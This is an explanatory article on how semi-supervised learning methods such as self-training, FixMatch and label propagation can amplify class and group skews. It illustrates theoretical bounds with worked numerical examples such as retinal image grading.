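# Bias amplification in semi-supervised learning and testing before deployment

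## How models learn from few labels, and where skews enter

Semi-supervised learning trains a machine-learning model on a small set of examples that people have labelled and a much larger unlabelled pool. In most versions, a model predicts the missing labels and then trains on the completed data. Engineers use these methods to build label-efficient models, which reach good accuracy with few human labels. Average accuracy often rises, but even then, accuracy for some classes or groups of people can stay the same or fall because the model's guesses about them were worse from the start.

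*Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2025) includes a benchmark task in which a classifier grades photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. The training set holds 36,825 images in five classes. In one version of the task, the model gets human labels for 80 images per class, 400 in all, and the other 36,425 images form the unlabeled pool.

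Labels are scarce here because someone qualified has to make them. A clinic can photograph thousands of eyes cheaply, but a doctor has to spend time grading each photograph. The unlabeled pool is cheap because nobody checks it, so nobody knows exactly what it contains.

On this task, adding the unlabelled pool often lowered accuracy compared with training the same model on the labelled images alone. Zhang and colleagues adapted each of two large pretrained vision models in two ways and tried 40 and 80 labels per class. FixMatch, a popular semi-supervised method, did worse than the labels-only baseline in six of those eight combinations. In one of the six, accuracy was 48.0% without the pool and 41.2% with it. On satellite images with two labels per class, however, FixMatch raised one model's accuracy from 72.1% to 77.4%.

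### The self-training loop

Self-training is among the oldest of these methods, and the easiest to follow. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Training*, survey its many variants, which share one loop:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled examples.
2. Run it on the pool. For each retinal image it outputs a probability for each of the five classes.
3. Keep the images whose highest probability reaches a set minimum, the confidence threshold, and give each of them its most probable class as a label. A label that comes from a model is a pseudo-label.
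4. Add those images to the training set, train again, and return to step 2 until the pool is empty or no remaining image clears the threshold.

With a threshold of 0.95, an image that the model assigns to "severe" with probability 0.97 enters the training set as a severe case. An image with probability 0.60 stays out for that round and may never be added.

The selection in step 3 matters because, as Amini and colleagues explain, if a single model labelled the whole pool at once, retraining would produce a classifier that performs just like the first. Zhang and colleagues did label the whole pool at once, but their pseudo-labels came from a vote among several differently pretrained and adapted models, so the final model could learn something new.

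A low threshold admits wrong labels. A very high one relies heavily on the model's confidence, which may be distorted because the model learned from only a few hundred labels. It can also select mostly easy images that add little, a risk described in *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (2026). Easy images are also unlikely to be a fair sample of patients, because they will tend to come from the common classes and familiar cameras. Thresholds work in practice, but according to *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* (2026), their justification is still heuristic, and they introduce a bias of their own when an analyst uses the resulting labels in a regression.

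### Consistency training and label propagation

Consistency training assumes that a small change to an image should not change its class. *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) combines this idea with pseudo-labels. It makes two copies of each unlabeled image. It alters one lightly, by flipping it or shifting it by up to an eighth of its width or height, and distorts the other heavily, with strong image transformations and a blanked-out patch. If the model gives a class a probability of at least 0.95 on the light copy, that class becomes the pseudo-label, and training pushes the model to predict it for the heavy copy.

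All of this happens inside ordinary training, without separate rounds. Each step uses 64 labelled images and 448 from the pool, and minimises

total loss = loss on labelled images + λ × loss on pseudo-labelled images,

where λ sets the weight of the pool (1 in most of the experiments). Pool images below the threshold count as zero in the second term. Early on, few predictions reach 0.95, so the human labels dominate. The pool's influence grows as the model becomes more confident, whether or not the confidence is deserved.

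On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, Sohn and colleagues reached 94.93% accuracy with 250 labels and 88.61% with 40. The difference between the two copies was essential. Training diverged when the copy used for labelling was heavily distorted, and when both copies were only lightly altered, accuracy peaked at 45% and then collapsed to 12%, close to chance. Later methods mostly changed the threshold. *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) lists FlexMatch, which adapts the threshold to each class, and FreeMatch, which adjusts it automatically.

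Label propagation gives unlabelled examples pseudo-labels based on their similarity to other examples. It links each example to its nearest neighbours in a graph, and the known labels spread along the links. In each round, every unlabelled example takes a weighted mixture of its neighbours' labels, and the human-labelled examples return to their original labels. Iscen, Tolias and colleagues (2019), in *Label Propagation for Deep Semi-supervised Learning*, measured similarity with the features of the network they were training, and alternated between spreading labels and training on them. The graph can favour some classes over others, and *LaplaceNet* (2021) describes unbalanced pseudo-labels as a common problem with the approach.

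### The assumption underneath

All these methods rely on an assumption about how unlabelled examples carry information about labels. Usually they assume that examples in the same dense cluster share a class, so the unlabelled pool helps locate the boundaries between classes. This assumption fits cars and dogs better than the stages of a disease, which change gradually from one to the next. That may partly explain why the retinal pool helped so little.

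Another assumption is that the labelled set and the unlabelled pool resemble each other and the target data, meaning data from the population and setting in which people will use the model. *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?* (Göpfert, Ben-David and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the labelled examples and the pool are independent draws from the same distribution, and measures the classifier's errors on that distribution.

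Real unlabelled pools often differ from the labelled set, which breaks a standard assumption of semi-supervised learning. *Robust Semi-Supervised Learning in Open Environments* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2024) describes three kinds of difference. The pool may contain classes that the labelled set lacks. It may lack some of the features, as when the labelled images are in colour and some pool images are in greyscale. Or it may follow a different distribution, as when the labelled set consists of photographs and the pool includes cartoons. Any of these can make a model less accurate than one trained on the labelled data alone. Checking the pool by hand would require the human labour that semi-supervised learning is meant to avoid. *Beyond Distribution Estimation* (2026) reports that standard methods still typically assume matching, uniform class distributions, and it traces biased pseudo-labels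 to violations of that assumption.

### Four skews

A skew is an unequal representation of classes or groups in a dataset, or an association between the two. A group here is a part of the population that shares an attribute such as sex, region or hospital. To show how skews affect a prediction, *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) expresses the probability that a classifier gives a label as a product of three factors: how well the features that truly define the label fit it, how strongly the attributes go with that label in the training data, and how common the label is.

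Unequal class sizes affect the model through the last factor. A screening clinic will usually photograph many more healthy eyes than severely diseased ones, so a classifier trained on its images will be biased towards predicting "healthy". *Keep It on a Leash* (2025) gives the example of a set of vehicle images with many cars and few ambulances.

Groups can be unequal even when the classes are balanced. For example, few of the patients may come from one region or hospital. The classifier's predictions for these patients are then less confident. In the extreme case, the training data contain nobody from that group.

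An association between group and label causes a different problem. If most of the severe cases come from a specialist hospital with its own brand of camera, the classifier can score well by recognising the camera, but it will then fail wherever the camera and the disease are not associated.

Real datasets often mix these skews. One chest X-ray dataset in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues has all three. Of its 338,134 training images, 88.5% belong to the largest combination of attribute and label, and 574 (0.2%) belong to the smallest.

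The remaining skew occurs when the labelled set does not represent the pool. A well-meant effort to balance the classes can cause it, because a set with eighty labelled images of each class is even and the clinic's pool is not. It can also occur when the classes are balanced. Sohn and colleagues trained FixMatch with ten labelled images, one per class. Median accuracy was 78% when those images were highly typical, 65% when they came from the middle of the range of typicality, and 10%, the same as random guessing, when they were outliers. They ranked the images with models that had seen every label, so the experiment shows the problem but does not offer a way to choose which images to label.

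Before anyone labels the pool, a developer can count the examples in each group, provided that someone recorded the group attribute. Class sizes are harder to determine because, as *Sampling Control for Imbalanced Calibration in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2025) notes, the pool's class distribution is unknown when the labels are missing. Pseudo-label counts are an unreliable substitute, because even high-confidence pseudo-labels can contain substantial errors, and the counts then reproduce the model's biases.

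Developers can measure the association between group and label only in labelled data. A group that makes up 2% of patients would supply about eight of the 400 labelled retinal images, too few to estimate that association well. Developers can detect only some mismatches between the labelled set and the unlabelled pool. Guo and colleagues observe that a difference in features can be detected without labels, so greyscale images in the pool are easy to find, but a different mix of disease grades is not.

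Decisions about people also split cases into labeled and unlabeled. A lender, for example, learns who repays only among the applicants it accepted. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) deals with this kind of setting. The decision-maker can compute each group's acceptance rate directly, but any fairness measure that depends on the true outcome needs labels for rejected applicants, which are never observed.

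### Confirmation bias

A wrong pseudo-label does more harm than an ordinary labelling mistake because the model trains on its own error, becomes more confident in it, and is then harder to correct. Researchers call this confirmation bias, after the human habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues took the term from earlier work and gave the standard demonstration of the effect in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019).

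In one experiment, researchers trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 500 labels and used its own predictions as labels for the remaining images. Its error rate was 52.44%. The same kind of network trained on only 500 labelled images, with stronger regularisation and a different test split, had an error rate of 43.64%, so using the unlabelled images this way may well have been worse than not using them. The network's certainty about the images it got wrong also rose steeply during training.

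The scarcity of labels explains much of this. With 500 labels and batches of 100 images, each batch contains about one human label, and the model generates the rest. Arazo and colleagues trained on blended pairs of images with labels blended to match, which makes a network less overconfident, and put at least 16 human-labelled images in every batch. With 500 labels, blending alone cut the error to 32.10%, and the two changes together cut it to 13.68%. With 4,000 labels, the error was 11.40% without these changes and 6.90% with them.

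*MTSSL* (2026) still lists confirmation bias as a general weakness of semi-supervised methods and a confidence threshold as the main remedy. Voting also helps. The pseudo-labels that Zhang and colleagues pooled from several models gave average accuracies of 60.5% to 61.5% across their benchmark, compared with 51.6% to 56.0% for the labels-only baselines.

Arazo and colleagues worked only with balanced classes, so their experiment establishes the feedback but doesn't show which groups it harms most. When the data are skewed, those are likely to be minority groups, because if the first model is poor on a minority group, that group's pseudo-labels will be wrong most often. *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning* (2025) makes this argument and adds that the problem is worst when trusted labels are scarce and pseudo-labels abundant, which is when people choose semi-supervised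 learning.

### Inheriting a skew, amplifying it, and losing accuracy

Inheriting a skew, amplifying it and losing accuracy are easy to confuse. Suppose that 10% of the labelled eyes have severe disease. A model that assigns "severe" to 10% of new patients has inherited the proportion in its data, which may be wrong for the clinic. A model that assigns it to 6% has amplified the skew relative to the training data. A claim of bias amplification always needs a stated reference, either the training data or the labels-only baseline, and the size of the effect depends on which one a researcher picks. A model can also lose accuracy without changing the proportion, by calling exactly 10% of patients severe but picking the wrong ones. These errors can become more common in one group after the model trains on the unlabelled pool.

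Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021), in *The Rich Get Richer*, show that two of these can differ. They ran MixMatch, another semi-supervised method, on CIFAR-10 with 25 labels for each of the ten classes. Accuracy on "automobile" started high and kept rising, while accuracy on "dog" started low and stayed low. The gap between the classes widened, which is amplification measured against the starting point, even though accuracy on "dog" did not fall. When they cut the labels for five classes, including "dog", from 25 to 12 each, accuracy on "dog" fell as training on the pool continued.

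Pseudo-labeling can amplify differences in the first model's accuracy across classes. If the model does well on a class, that class receives mostly correct pseudo-labels, and training on them improves the model's accuracy on it further. A class on which the model does badly receives many wrong pseudo-labels, so adding more unlabeled data can give the model more wrong examples to learn from.

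## What theory says about pseudo-labelling

Pseudo-labelling can amplify a skew in at least three ways. A model that always assigns the most likely label can give every example the majority label. A confidence threshold can admit a larger share of one group than of another. And a model trained on pseudo-labels tends to repeat the mistakes of the model that made them. Theorists have analysed all three mathematically, but most of their results are upper bounds on the damage and rest on assumptions that real data often violate.

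### Taking the likeliest label

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, imagine a set of photographs of female healthcare workers. Two thirds of the women are nurses and the rest are doctors, but nothing in the photographs shows which are which. The most accurate classifier possible labels every photograph "nurse". It is right 67% of the time, but it never predicts "doctor".

A classifier could instead label a random two thirds of the photographs "nurse". That would keep the proportion, but its expected accuracy would be 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9, or about 56%, which is 11 points lower. A developer who chooses models by accuracy alone will therefore choose the one that amplifies the skew.

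Retraining on pseudo-labels then puts the amplified skew into the training data. Suppose a developer has 300 human-labelled photographs, 200 of them showing nurses, and adds 300 more that the most accurate classifier has labelled, all as "nurse". Now 500 of the 600 labels are "nurse", or 83%. If the new labels had been assigned at random in the original proportions, the share would have stayed near 67%.

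Taori and Hashimoto consider an image tagger whose users post the tagged photographs online, where the developer later collects them for training. In each round, the training set gains m new examples labelled by humans and k labelled by the current model, and the developer retrains the model on the whole set. They track one statistic, such as the share of photographs labelled "nurse", and measure amplification as the difference between its value in the model's predictions and its value in the human labels.

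How large the gap can grow depends on how faithfully the training procedure reproduces the proportions in its data. They call a procedure consistently calibrated, with error δ, if the share in the trained model's predictions differs on average from the share in its training data by at most δ. The condition has to hold for every possible labelling of the same kind of inputs, because the mix of labels drifts from round to round. Under that condition, they proved that in every round, however many there are,

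amplification ≤ (m + k)/m × δ.

The limit is finite because the human labels dilute the distortion. Each round, the k model-labelled examples bring in the existing distortion plus up to δ more, while the m human-labelled examples bring in none. The distortion in the training data stops growing when it reaches (k/m) × δ. The model trained on those data can add another δ, so the bound is (k/m) × δ + δ.

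The factor (m + k)/m is 2 if half of the new labels come from the model and 5 if 80% do. If the calibration error is two percentage points and the true share of nurses is 67%, the predicted share could reach 71% with a factor of 2 and 77% with a factor of 5. For the classifier that labels everyone a nurse, δ is at least 33 points, so even a factor of 2 pushes the limit past 100%, which makes the bound useless.

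Drawing labels at random from the model's probabilities satisfies the condition if those probabilities are within δ of the true ones. Taking the most likely label carries no such guarantee, though in practice the difference can be smaller because networks trained until they fit their training labels perfectly may behave as if they were sampling. Among inputs they cannot tell apart, they would predict each label about as often as it appears among such inputs in the training data. This is a conjecture with experimental support, and it covers only measures that depend on features the network can learn to recognise.

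The bound also assumes that the input distribution never changes and that the calibration error does not grow with the dataset. Nobody can observe δ directly, so Taori and Hashimoto estimated it from the first model, which, if anything, underestimates it. In most of their experiments the actual amplification stayed below the estimated limit, but in one, where a language model generated text by searching for the most likely output, repetition exceeded the limit.

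Semi-supervised learning also differs from this set-up in that the developer usually fixes the pool at the start, the method can choose which pool examples to use, and no fresh human labels arrive. The last difference matters a great deal, because fresh human labels are what limit the distortion. If the formula is applied anyway to the retinal task, with 400 human labels and 36,425 pseudo-labels in every round, it gives a factor of 92, so a calibration error of one point would allow almost any amount of distortion. FixMatch's batches, in which one image in eight has a human label, would give a factor of 8, but that understates the possible distortion because the same few labelled images are reused.

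A confidence threshold would block this mechanism if the model's probabilities were well calibrated. With a probability of 0.67 for "nurse" and a threshold of 0.95, none of these photographs would get a pseudo-label. But *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* points out that modern deep networks are systematically overconfident and that their probabilities become less reliable under distribution shift.

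The same work gives an exact formula for a related problem in auditing a model for bias. An auditor may know everyone's outcome but know the group of only a few people, and use a classifier to infer the group of the rest. If the auditor turns the classifier's probabilities into hard labels, the estimated difference between groups converges to the true difference times a factor κ, which was below one in every case examined.

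An example shows why. Suppose half of the people have an 80% probability of belonging to group 1, the other half have a 20% probability, and the auditor assigns everyone to a group using a 50% cut-off. One in five people on each side of the cut-off is then mislabelled, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 6, and κ is 0.6. An estimator that uses the probabilities directly recovers the full 10 points if the probabilities are correct. If they can be off by up to five points in the target data, the estimate can be off by up to 17% of the true gap. The formula applies only to a single regression and does not predict whether thresholding helps or hurts a classifier's accuracy.

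### Selection by confidence

A threshold can skew the training data even if every pseudo-label it keeps is correct. Suppose that 90% of the pool examples from group A clear the threshold, and 30% of those from group B. For every 100 examples in the pool:

| Pool (A:B) | Kept from A | Kept from B | Mix after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 45 | 15 | 75:25 |
| 80:20 | 72 | 6 | about 92:8 |

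The ratio of A to B triples in both rows because A's pass rate is three times B's. This skews the balanced pool and increases the skew in the other one.

Selection alone creates the skew, but the skew grows only if retraining drives the pass rates further apart. In a self-training loop that keeps the examples it has already accepted, the 50:50 pool has 5 examples from A and 35 from B left after the first round. If the pass rates stayed at 90% and 30%, the second round would add 4.5 and 10.5, and the mix would ease from 75:25 to 66:34. But the remaining examples are the ones the model found hard, so B's pass rate on them is likely to be lower. The model has also just trained on data dominated by A, which could widen the gap.

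*Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* shows this kind of selection in photographs of clouds. The researchers trained a classifier for seven types of sky and kept pseudo-labels with confidence above 0.95. Between 94.6% and 97.7% of the accepted labels were correct, but clear skies, which are easy to recognise, were over-represented among them, and mixed cloud, the smallest class and one of the hardest, was under-represented. Clear sky was over-represented because it was easy to recognise, since the training set has only 2,150 images of it against 3,003 of storm and rain clouds.

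Adding these accurate pseudo-labels brought only small and inconsistent gains over the labels-only baseline. The baseline already reached 73.0% accuracy with 40% of the labels, compared with 73.5% with all of them, so the pool could add little. High accuracy among accepted pseudo-labels is therefore weak evidence that a pool is useful or balanced.

*CoVar* (2026) describes the same pattern in image segmentation, where a model labels every pixel and confidence rules can exclude pixels from rare classes even when the predictions for them are correct. *Metric-DST* (2024) similarly argues against choosing only the most confident examples, because this strengthens any selection bias in the original labelled data. It instead relaxes the threshold, picks at random among the examples that clear it, and takes equal numbers of predicted positives and negatives, which does not necessarily balance the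 true classes.

In the cases discussed so far, the accepted labels have been mostly right. In a group where the model does badly, a confidence threshold can also make the accepted labels less accurate. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studied models that abstain when their confidence is below a threshold, which is the same rule that decides which pseudo-labels to keep.

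Jones and colleagues gave each prediction a margin, which is the model's confidence, made negative if the prediction is wrong. For a choice between two classes, their confidence measure is zero at a probability of 0.5 and about 1.47 at 0.95. Raising the confidence threshold discards predictions with margins near zero and keeps the confident ones, both right and wrong. They proved that if a group's margins follow a symmetric distribution from a broad family that includes the normal distribution, accuracy on the remaining predictions rises with the threshold when the group's overall accuracy is at least 50%, and falls when it is lower.

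For three invented groups whose margins follow normal curves with the same spread (a standard deviation of 1), a threshold of 0.95 would have these effects:

| Accuracy on all predictions | Share above the threshold | Accuracy above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | 33% | 98% |
| 60% | 15% | 72% |
| 40% | 15% | 28% |

The last group contributes fewer pseudo-labels than the first, and almost three quarters of them are wrong. A two-class model that is right 40% of the time has probably learned a false cue, such as the camera in the retinal example. It is then both most confident and most often wrong where the cue is strongest.

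Jones and colleagues ran experiments on five datasets of images and text, and average accuracy rose with the threshold on all of them. Accuracy in the worst group fell on one dataset, went both up and down on three, and rose slowly on the fifth. There, when the model answered half of the questions instead of all of them, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst.

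The theorem doesn't explain all the results. On two of the datasets where results were mixed, the worst group started above 50% accuracy, but its margins were asymmetric, so the symmetric case did not apply. Training the model for similar accuracy in all groups from the start was a partial remedy. Raising the threshold then improved accuracy in every group, but this kind of training requires a group label for every example.

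These findings concern a finished model that declines to answer some questions. They also apply directly to the accuracy of the pseudo-labels a model produces in one round. Predicting how retraining on those labels affects each group also requires a theory of how the second model learns from wrong labels.

### Inherited errors

Zhu and colleagues supplied such a theory along with the experiments described earlier. They considered a simple two-step procedure. A model trains on the labelled set until it converges, it labels the whole pool, and a second model trains on everything. For any one group, their Theorem 2 limits the second model's error, with probability 1 − q, as follows:

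error ≤ e × (N_U/N) + s + √(2 ln(4/q)/N).

Here e is the error of the labels-only baseline, N_U is the number of pool examples, and N is the number of all training examples, labelled and unlabelled.

The term e × (N_U/N) is the share of wrong labels in the combined training data. If the pool makes up 95% of the data, a group on which the baseline errs 10% of the time gets 9.5% wrong labels, and a group on which it errs 40% of the time gets 38%. Zhu and colleagues regard this term as the main source of disparity, and the model creates these wrong labels before it trains on the pool.

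The term s measures how undecided the pseudo-labels are. Some methods train on probabilities ("two thirds nurse, one third doctor") instead of a single class, and s is the chance that a label drawn from those probabilities differs from the likeliest one. For that photograph, s is one third. For hard labels it is zero, so this term adds nothing to the bound, even though hard labels amplify the skew in the nurse example. The two results are compatible because Theorem 2 limits how often the second model is wrong, while the feedback bound limits how far its mix of labels drifts, and a developer can improve one while worsening the other.

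The last term shrinks as the training set grows, and it is the reason to use a pool at all. The matching bound for the labels-only baseline has the same form, with the number of labelled examples in place of N. Take two groups that each have 40 labelled examples and 760 in the pool, and set q at 0.05. Assume also that the true labels contain no noise. Sampling error then contributes 46.8 points to the bound without the pool and 10.5 points with it, so the pool removes 36.3 points. What it adds in wrong labels differs between the groups:

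| Baseline error | Bound without the pool | Wrong labels added | Bound with the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46.8% | 9.5 points | 20.0% |
| 40% | 46.8% | 38.0 points | 48.5% |

On these numbers, the pool seems to help the first group a lot and slightly harm the second. In general, as Zhu and colleagues derived, the pool can hurt a group when the share of wrong pseudo-labels is larger than the reduction in sampling error.

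In the table, the first group's real error is 10%, far below both bounds, so the drop in its bound from 46.8% to 20.0% doesn't establish that its accuracy improved. One group can also have a larger bound than another without having a larger error.

Zhu and colleagues partly answer this with a lower bound on the same quantity. If the second model reproduces its training labels with accuracy 1 − ε, its true error is at least (1 − 2ε) times the share of wrong labels. With ε at 2%, the error would be at least about 36.5% for the second group and 9.1% for the first. This argument is much stronger than a comparison of upper bounds, but it assumes that the second model learns wrong labels as readily as right ones. If wrong labels are harder to reproduce, because they conflict with similar examples that have correct labels, the second model can do better than its teacher, and much of the practical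 work on semi-supervised learning tries to bring this about.

The two-step procedure is also a worst case because it assigns pseudo-labels only once. Methods such as MixMatch update them throughout training, so an early mistake need not be permanent. Zhu and colleagues suggest this as one reason why some classes with a baseline accuracy below 30% still benefited from the unlabelled data in their experiments.

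The sampling term is optimistic because it counts all N examples as independent, although a pseudo-label depends on the image it came from and on the model that made it. The effective number lies somewhere between the number of labelled examples and N. Zhu and colleagues note that poor image alterations reduce this number, which could become a major source of disparity. The inequality behind the term also assumes a classifier chosen before anyone looks at the data, but the proof applies it to one trained on those data. A stricter version would add a penalty for how flexible the model is, so the term is better for showing how error shrinks with more data than for calculating the error.

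Finally, the theorem assumes that the labelled set and the pool come from the same distribution. If a baseline mislabels 10% of images like those in the labelled set but 25% of the images in the pool, the share of wrong labels is 23.75% instead of 9.5%. Nobody would notice the difference from the labelled data.

### When unlabelled data provably help

Some theorems favour pseudo-labelling. *Keep It on a Leash* proves that a method that adds pseudo-labels gradually and adjusts its classifier to the known class mix can lower its error as the pseudo-labelled set grows. The proof assumes that the share of wrong pseudo-labels does not rise as more are added.

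That share is an average over all classes, so it can fall while the error rate for one class rises. Suppose 95% of the pseudo-labels belong to a common class and the rest to a rare one. If the error rate falls from 10% to 5% for the common class but rises from 40% to 60% for the rare class, the overall share of wrong labels drops from 11.5% to about 7.8%, which meets the condition even though the rare class is much worse off.

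Göpfert and colleagues asked the more basic question of when even the best method can gain from a pool of unlabelled data. They compared the best method that has a pool with the best method that has only labelled data, each on its worst-case problem, and looked at how fast the avoidable error shrinks as the number of labels grows. They count a pool as helpful only if it improves that rate. Their negative results therefore don't rule out a pool that halves the avoidable error at every sample size, which would be valuable in practice.

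A pool of unlabelled data cannot make an unlearnable problem learnable. Someone with enough labelled examples can ignore some of the labels and treat those examples as a pool. So if a task can be learned from some labelled examples plus a pool, it can also be learned from a larger set of labelled examples alone.

The inputs must also carry information about the labels. If the labels in even a small part of the input space could be anything, unlabelled data does not improve the rate. Göpfert and colleagues also built a problem in which it does. There are only two possible inputs, and the probability that an input has label 1 equals its frequency. The more common input is therefore more likely to have label 1, and counting unlabelled examples can show which input that is. With ℓ labels alone, the avoidable error shrinks like 1/√ℓ. With ℓ² unlabelled examples as well, it shrinks at least as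 fast as 1/ℓ. Ignoring constants, adding 10,000 unlabelled examples to 100 labels reduces the avoidable error from 0.1 to 0.01.

The labels are unnecessary in this example, which is hardly realistic. By combining it with an ordinary learning problem, they built a case where labels still matter and unlabelled data speeds up learning by a limited amount. They also showed that when the labels-only error shrinks as a power of the number of labels, the unlabelled pool must grow faster than the labelled set for the rate to improve. A project that always collects 20 unlabelled examples per label may therefore have a lower error, but that error won't shrink at a faster rate as labels are added.

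The combined problem has the learning rate of the slower of its two halves, which matters if the halves are different groups of people. If images of most patients fall into clusters that match their diagnoses, and images of a minority do not, a pool of unlabelled images can speed up learning for the majority while the minority's error shrinks no faster than before. Göpfert and colleagues did not analyse groups of people, and they left open whether the conditions they found arise naturally.

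### Subtracting the pseudo-label loss

If wrong pseudo-labels are the problem, a developer can try to measure their effect and remove it. The labelled set makes this possible, because a model can produce pseudo-labels for those examples too, and there the right answers are known. *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning*, from 2025, builds a training method on this idea. A fixed model, the teacher, makes the pseudo-labels, and a second model, the student, minimises

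loss with human labels + λ × (pseudo-label loss on the pool − pseudo-label loss on the labelled set).

With λ = 0 this is ordinary training on the labelled set. With λ = 1 the correction applies in full.

If the labelled set and the pool come from the same distribution, the teacher makes the same kinds of mistakes on both. The two pseudo-label losses then cancel on average, whatever the teacher's quality, and the expected loss is the one that human labels alone would give. The pool reduces noise, since the pseudo-label loss varies much less on a huge pool than on a small labelled set.

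Estimating a proportion is a simpler case of the same calculation. Suppose doctors find severe disease in 10% of the labelled eyes. The teacher finds it in 6.5% of the same eyes and in 6% of the pool. The corrected estimate is 10 + (6 − 6.5) = 9.5%, whereas the pool's pseudo-labels alone give 6%. In the nurse example, the teacher labels everyone a nurse in both sets, so the difference is zero and the estimate equals the proportion in the human labels.

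The correction adds variance when the teacher is bad, and λ controls how much. The paper gives a formula for the best λ. With 20 pool examples per label, and pseudo-label errors that add a tenth as much noise as ordinary sampling, the best λ is about 0.87, and the limit on the noise in each training step falls to 13% of its value with labels alone. If the errors add nine times as much noise as sampling, the best λ is about 0.1 and the limit falls only to 90%. A bad teacher therefore brings almost no benefit but does little harm. Since nobody knows these quantities in advance, the method adjusts λ during training to keep the steps as small and steady as it can, and the paper proves that this works nearly as well as knowing the best λ.

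The tests of the corrected method used data where the teacher was bad for one group. In a simulation with 20 labelled cases and a pool of 1,000 unlabelled ones, the teacher was perfect on 80% of cases and biased on the rest. Ordinary pseudo-labelling did well on the 80% but worse than the labels-only baseline on the rest, where the corrected method tended to be best. The pattern was similar when a network estimated ages from about 700 labelled photographs of faces and a pool of 16,500. The teacher was trained on about 800 faces of people over 30 and as few as 10 of younger people. Ordinary pseudo-labelling could then do worse than training on the labelled photographs alone, and the corrected method did better than both.

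The guarantee's first condition is that the teacher stays fixed, so the proofs about speed and noise do not extend to self-training, where the teacher keeps changing. In the experiments on house prices and faces, the teacher also trained on labelled examples that the student never used. A teacher usually makes fewer mistakes on examples it has trained on than on the pool, so reusing them would make the correction too small. But using separate examples for the teacher and student divides a scarce supply of labels in two.

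Small groups are a problem even when those conditions hold. The correction is right on average for such a group, but it depends on the group's few labelled examples.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the labelled set and the pool come from the same distribution, which the researchers call a key limitation. In the retinal task, with its five balanced classes, severe disease would make up 20% of the labelled set. Suppose its true share in the pool is 5%, and the teacher misses 40% of severe cases in both sets and raises no false alarms. The teacher then classifies 12% of the labelled set and 3% of the pool as severe, and the corrected estimate is 20 + (3 − 12) = 11%, more than double the truth. The uncorrected estimate, 3%, is closer. A developer who balances the labelled classes has to reweight the labelled examples to match the pool before making the correction, which requires knowing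 the pool's class mix.

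## What theory says about label propagation

Unlike self-training, which takes each pseudo-label from a model's prediction, label propagation uses an example's position in a graph, so its skews depend on which examples are connected and where the labelled ones are. With very few labels, it can assign almost the whole unlabelled pool to one class, even if the labelled set and the pool are both balanced. If the graph mostly links members of the same group, choosing the labelled people unevenly can also lead to different predictions for the groups.

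### The averaging rule

Each example is a node in the graph, and the edge between two similar examples i and j has a weight w(i,j) that increases with their similarity. *Poisson Learning* (Calder, Cook and colleagues, 2020) built such a graph from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. The paper used a neural network to reduce each image to 20 numbers and linked the image to its ten nearest neighbours. The tenth neighbour got a weight of 0.02, and a neighbour at half that distance got 0.37. The degree d(i) of a node is the total weight of its edges, so a node with many close neighbours has a high degree.

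The standard version of the method comes from Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty (2003), in *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions*. With two classes, each node has a score u(i) between 0 and 1 for membership of class 1. Labelled nodes keep their true score of 1 or 0. Each unlabelled node must have the weighted average of its neighbours' scores:

u(i) = Σⱼ w(i,j) × u(j) / d(i).

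The repeated averaging described earlier converges to these scores. Nodes that score above 0.5 go to class 1. With more than two classes, each node has one score per class and goes to the class with the highest score.

In a chain of four nodes with equal edge weights, the left end belongs to class 1 and scores 1, and the right end belongs to class 2 and scores 0. From left to right, the two middle nodes score 2/3, which is the average of 1 and 1/3, and 1/3, which is the average of 2/3 and 0.

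Each score u(i) is also the probability that a random walk from unlabelled node i reaches a class 1 label before any other label. At each step, the walk follows an edge chosen with probability proportional to its weight. From the left middle node of the chain, the walk reaches the left end first with probability 2/3.

### Why a few labels are not enough

A walk is informative only if it reaches a label while still near its starting point. On a graph like this one, a long walk visits each node in proportion to its degree, wherever it began. Calder and colleagues found that walks usually settled into that pattern within 100 to 500 steps. With one label per digit, only ten of the 70,000 nodes have labels, so after that a walk lands on a labelled node about once in 7,000 steps, if those nodes have average degree. Most walks therefore end at a label unrelated to where they started.

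Labelled nodes with higher degrees catch more of these walks, so nearly every unlabelled node gets the same score:

u(i) ≈ sum of d × y over the labelled nodes / sum of d over the labelled nodes,

where y is 1 for a class 1 label and 0 otherwise.

Suppose each class has one labelled node, with degree 12 for class 1 and degree 8 for class 2. Almost every node then scores about 12/20 = 0.6 for class 1 and 0.4 for class 2, so the method assigns almost the whole pool to class 1, even if the classes are equal in size. The labelled set is split 50:50, but the predictions are close to 100:0. This is an extreme case of bias amplification, caused only by one labelled example having closer neighbours than the other.

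More labels don't remove the problem if labelled points are still rare. *Consistency of semi-supervised learning, stochastic tug-of-war games, and the p-Laplacian* (2024) notes that the class whose labelled points have the largest total degree is predicted everywhere. With twelve labels for one class, eight for the other and equal degrees, the scores are again 0.6 and 0.4, so a 60:40 skew in the labelled set becomes nearly total in the output.

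The averaging rule gives the scores that minimise a sum over all edges, in which each edge contributes its weight times the squared difference between the scores at its two ends. This also explains why the scores flatten. If all unlabelled nodes share one score c, only the edges at the two labelled nodes contribute, and the sum is 12(1 − c)² + 8c². This is smallest at c = 0.6, where it equals 4.8. If every node had its correct score of 1 or 0, the sum would be the total weight of the edges between the classes, which tends to grow as the pool grows.

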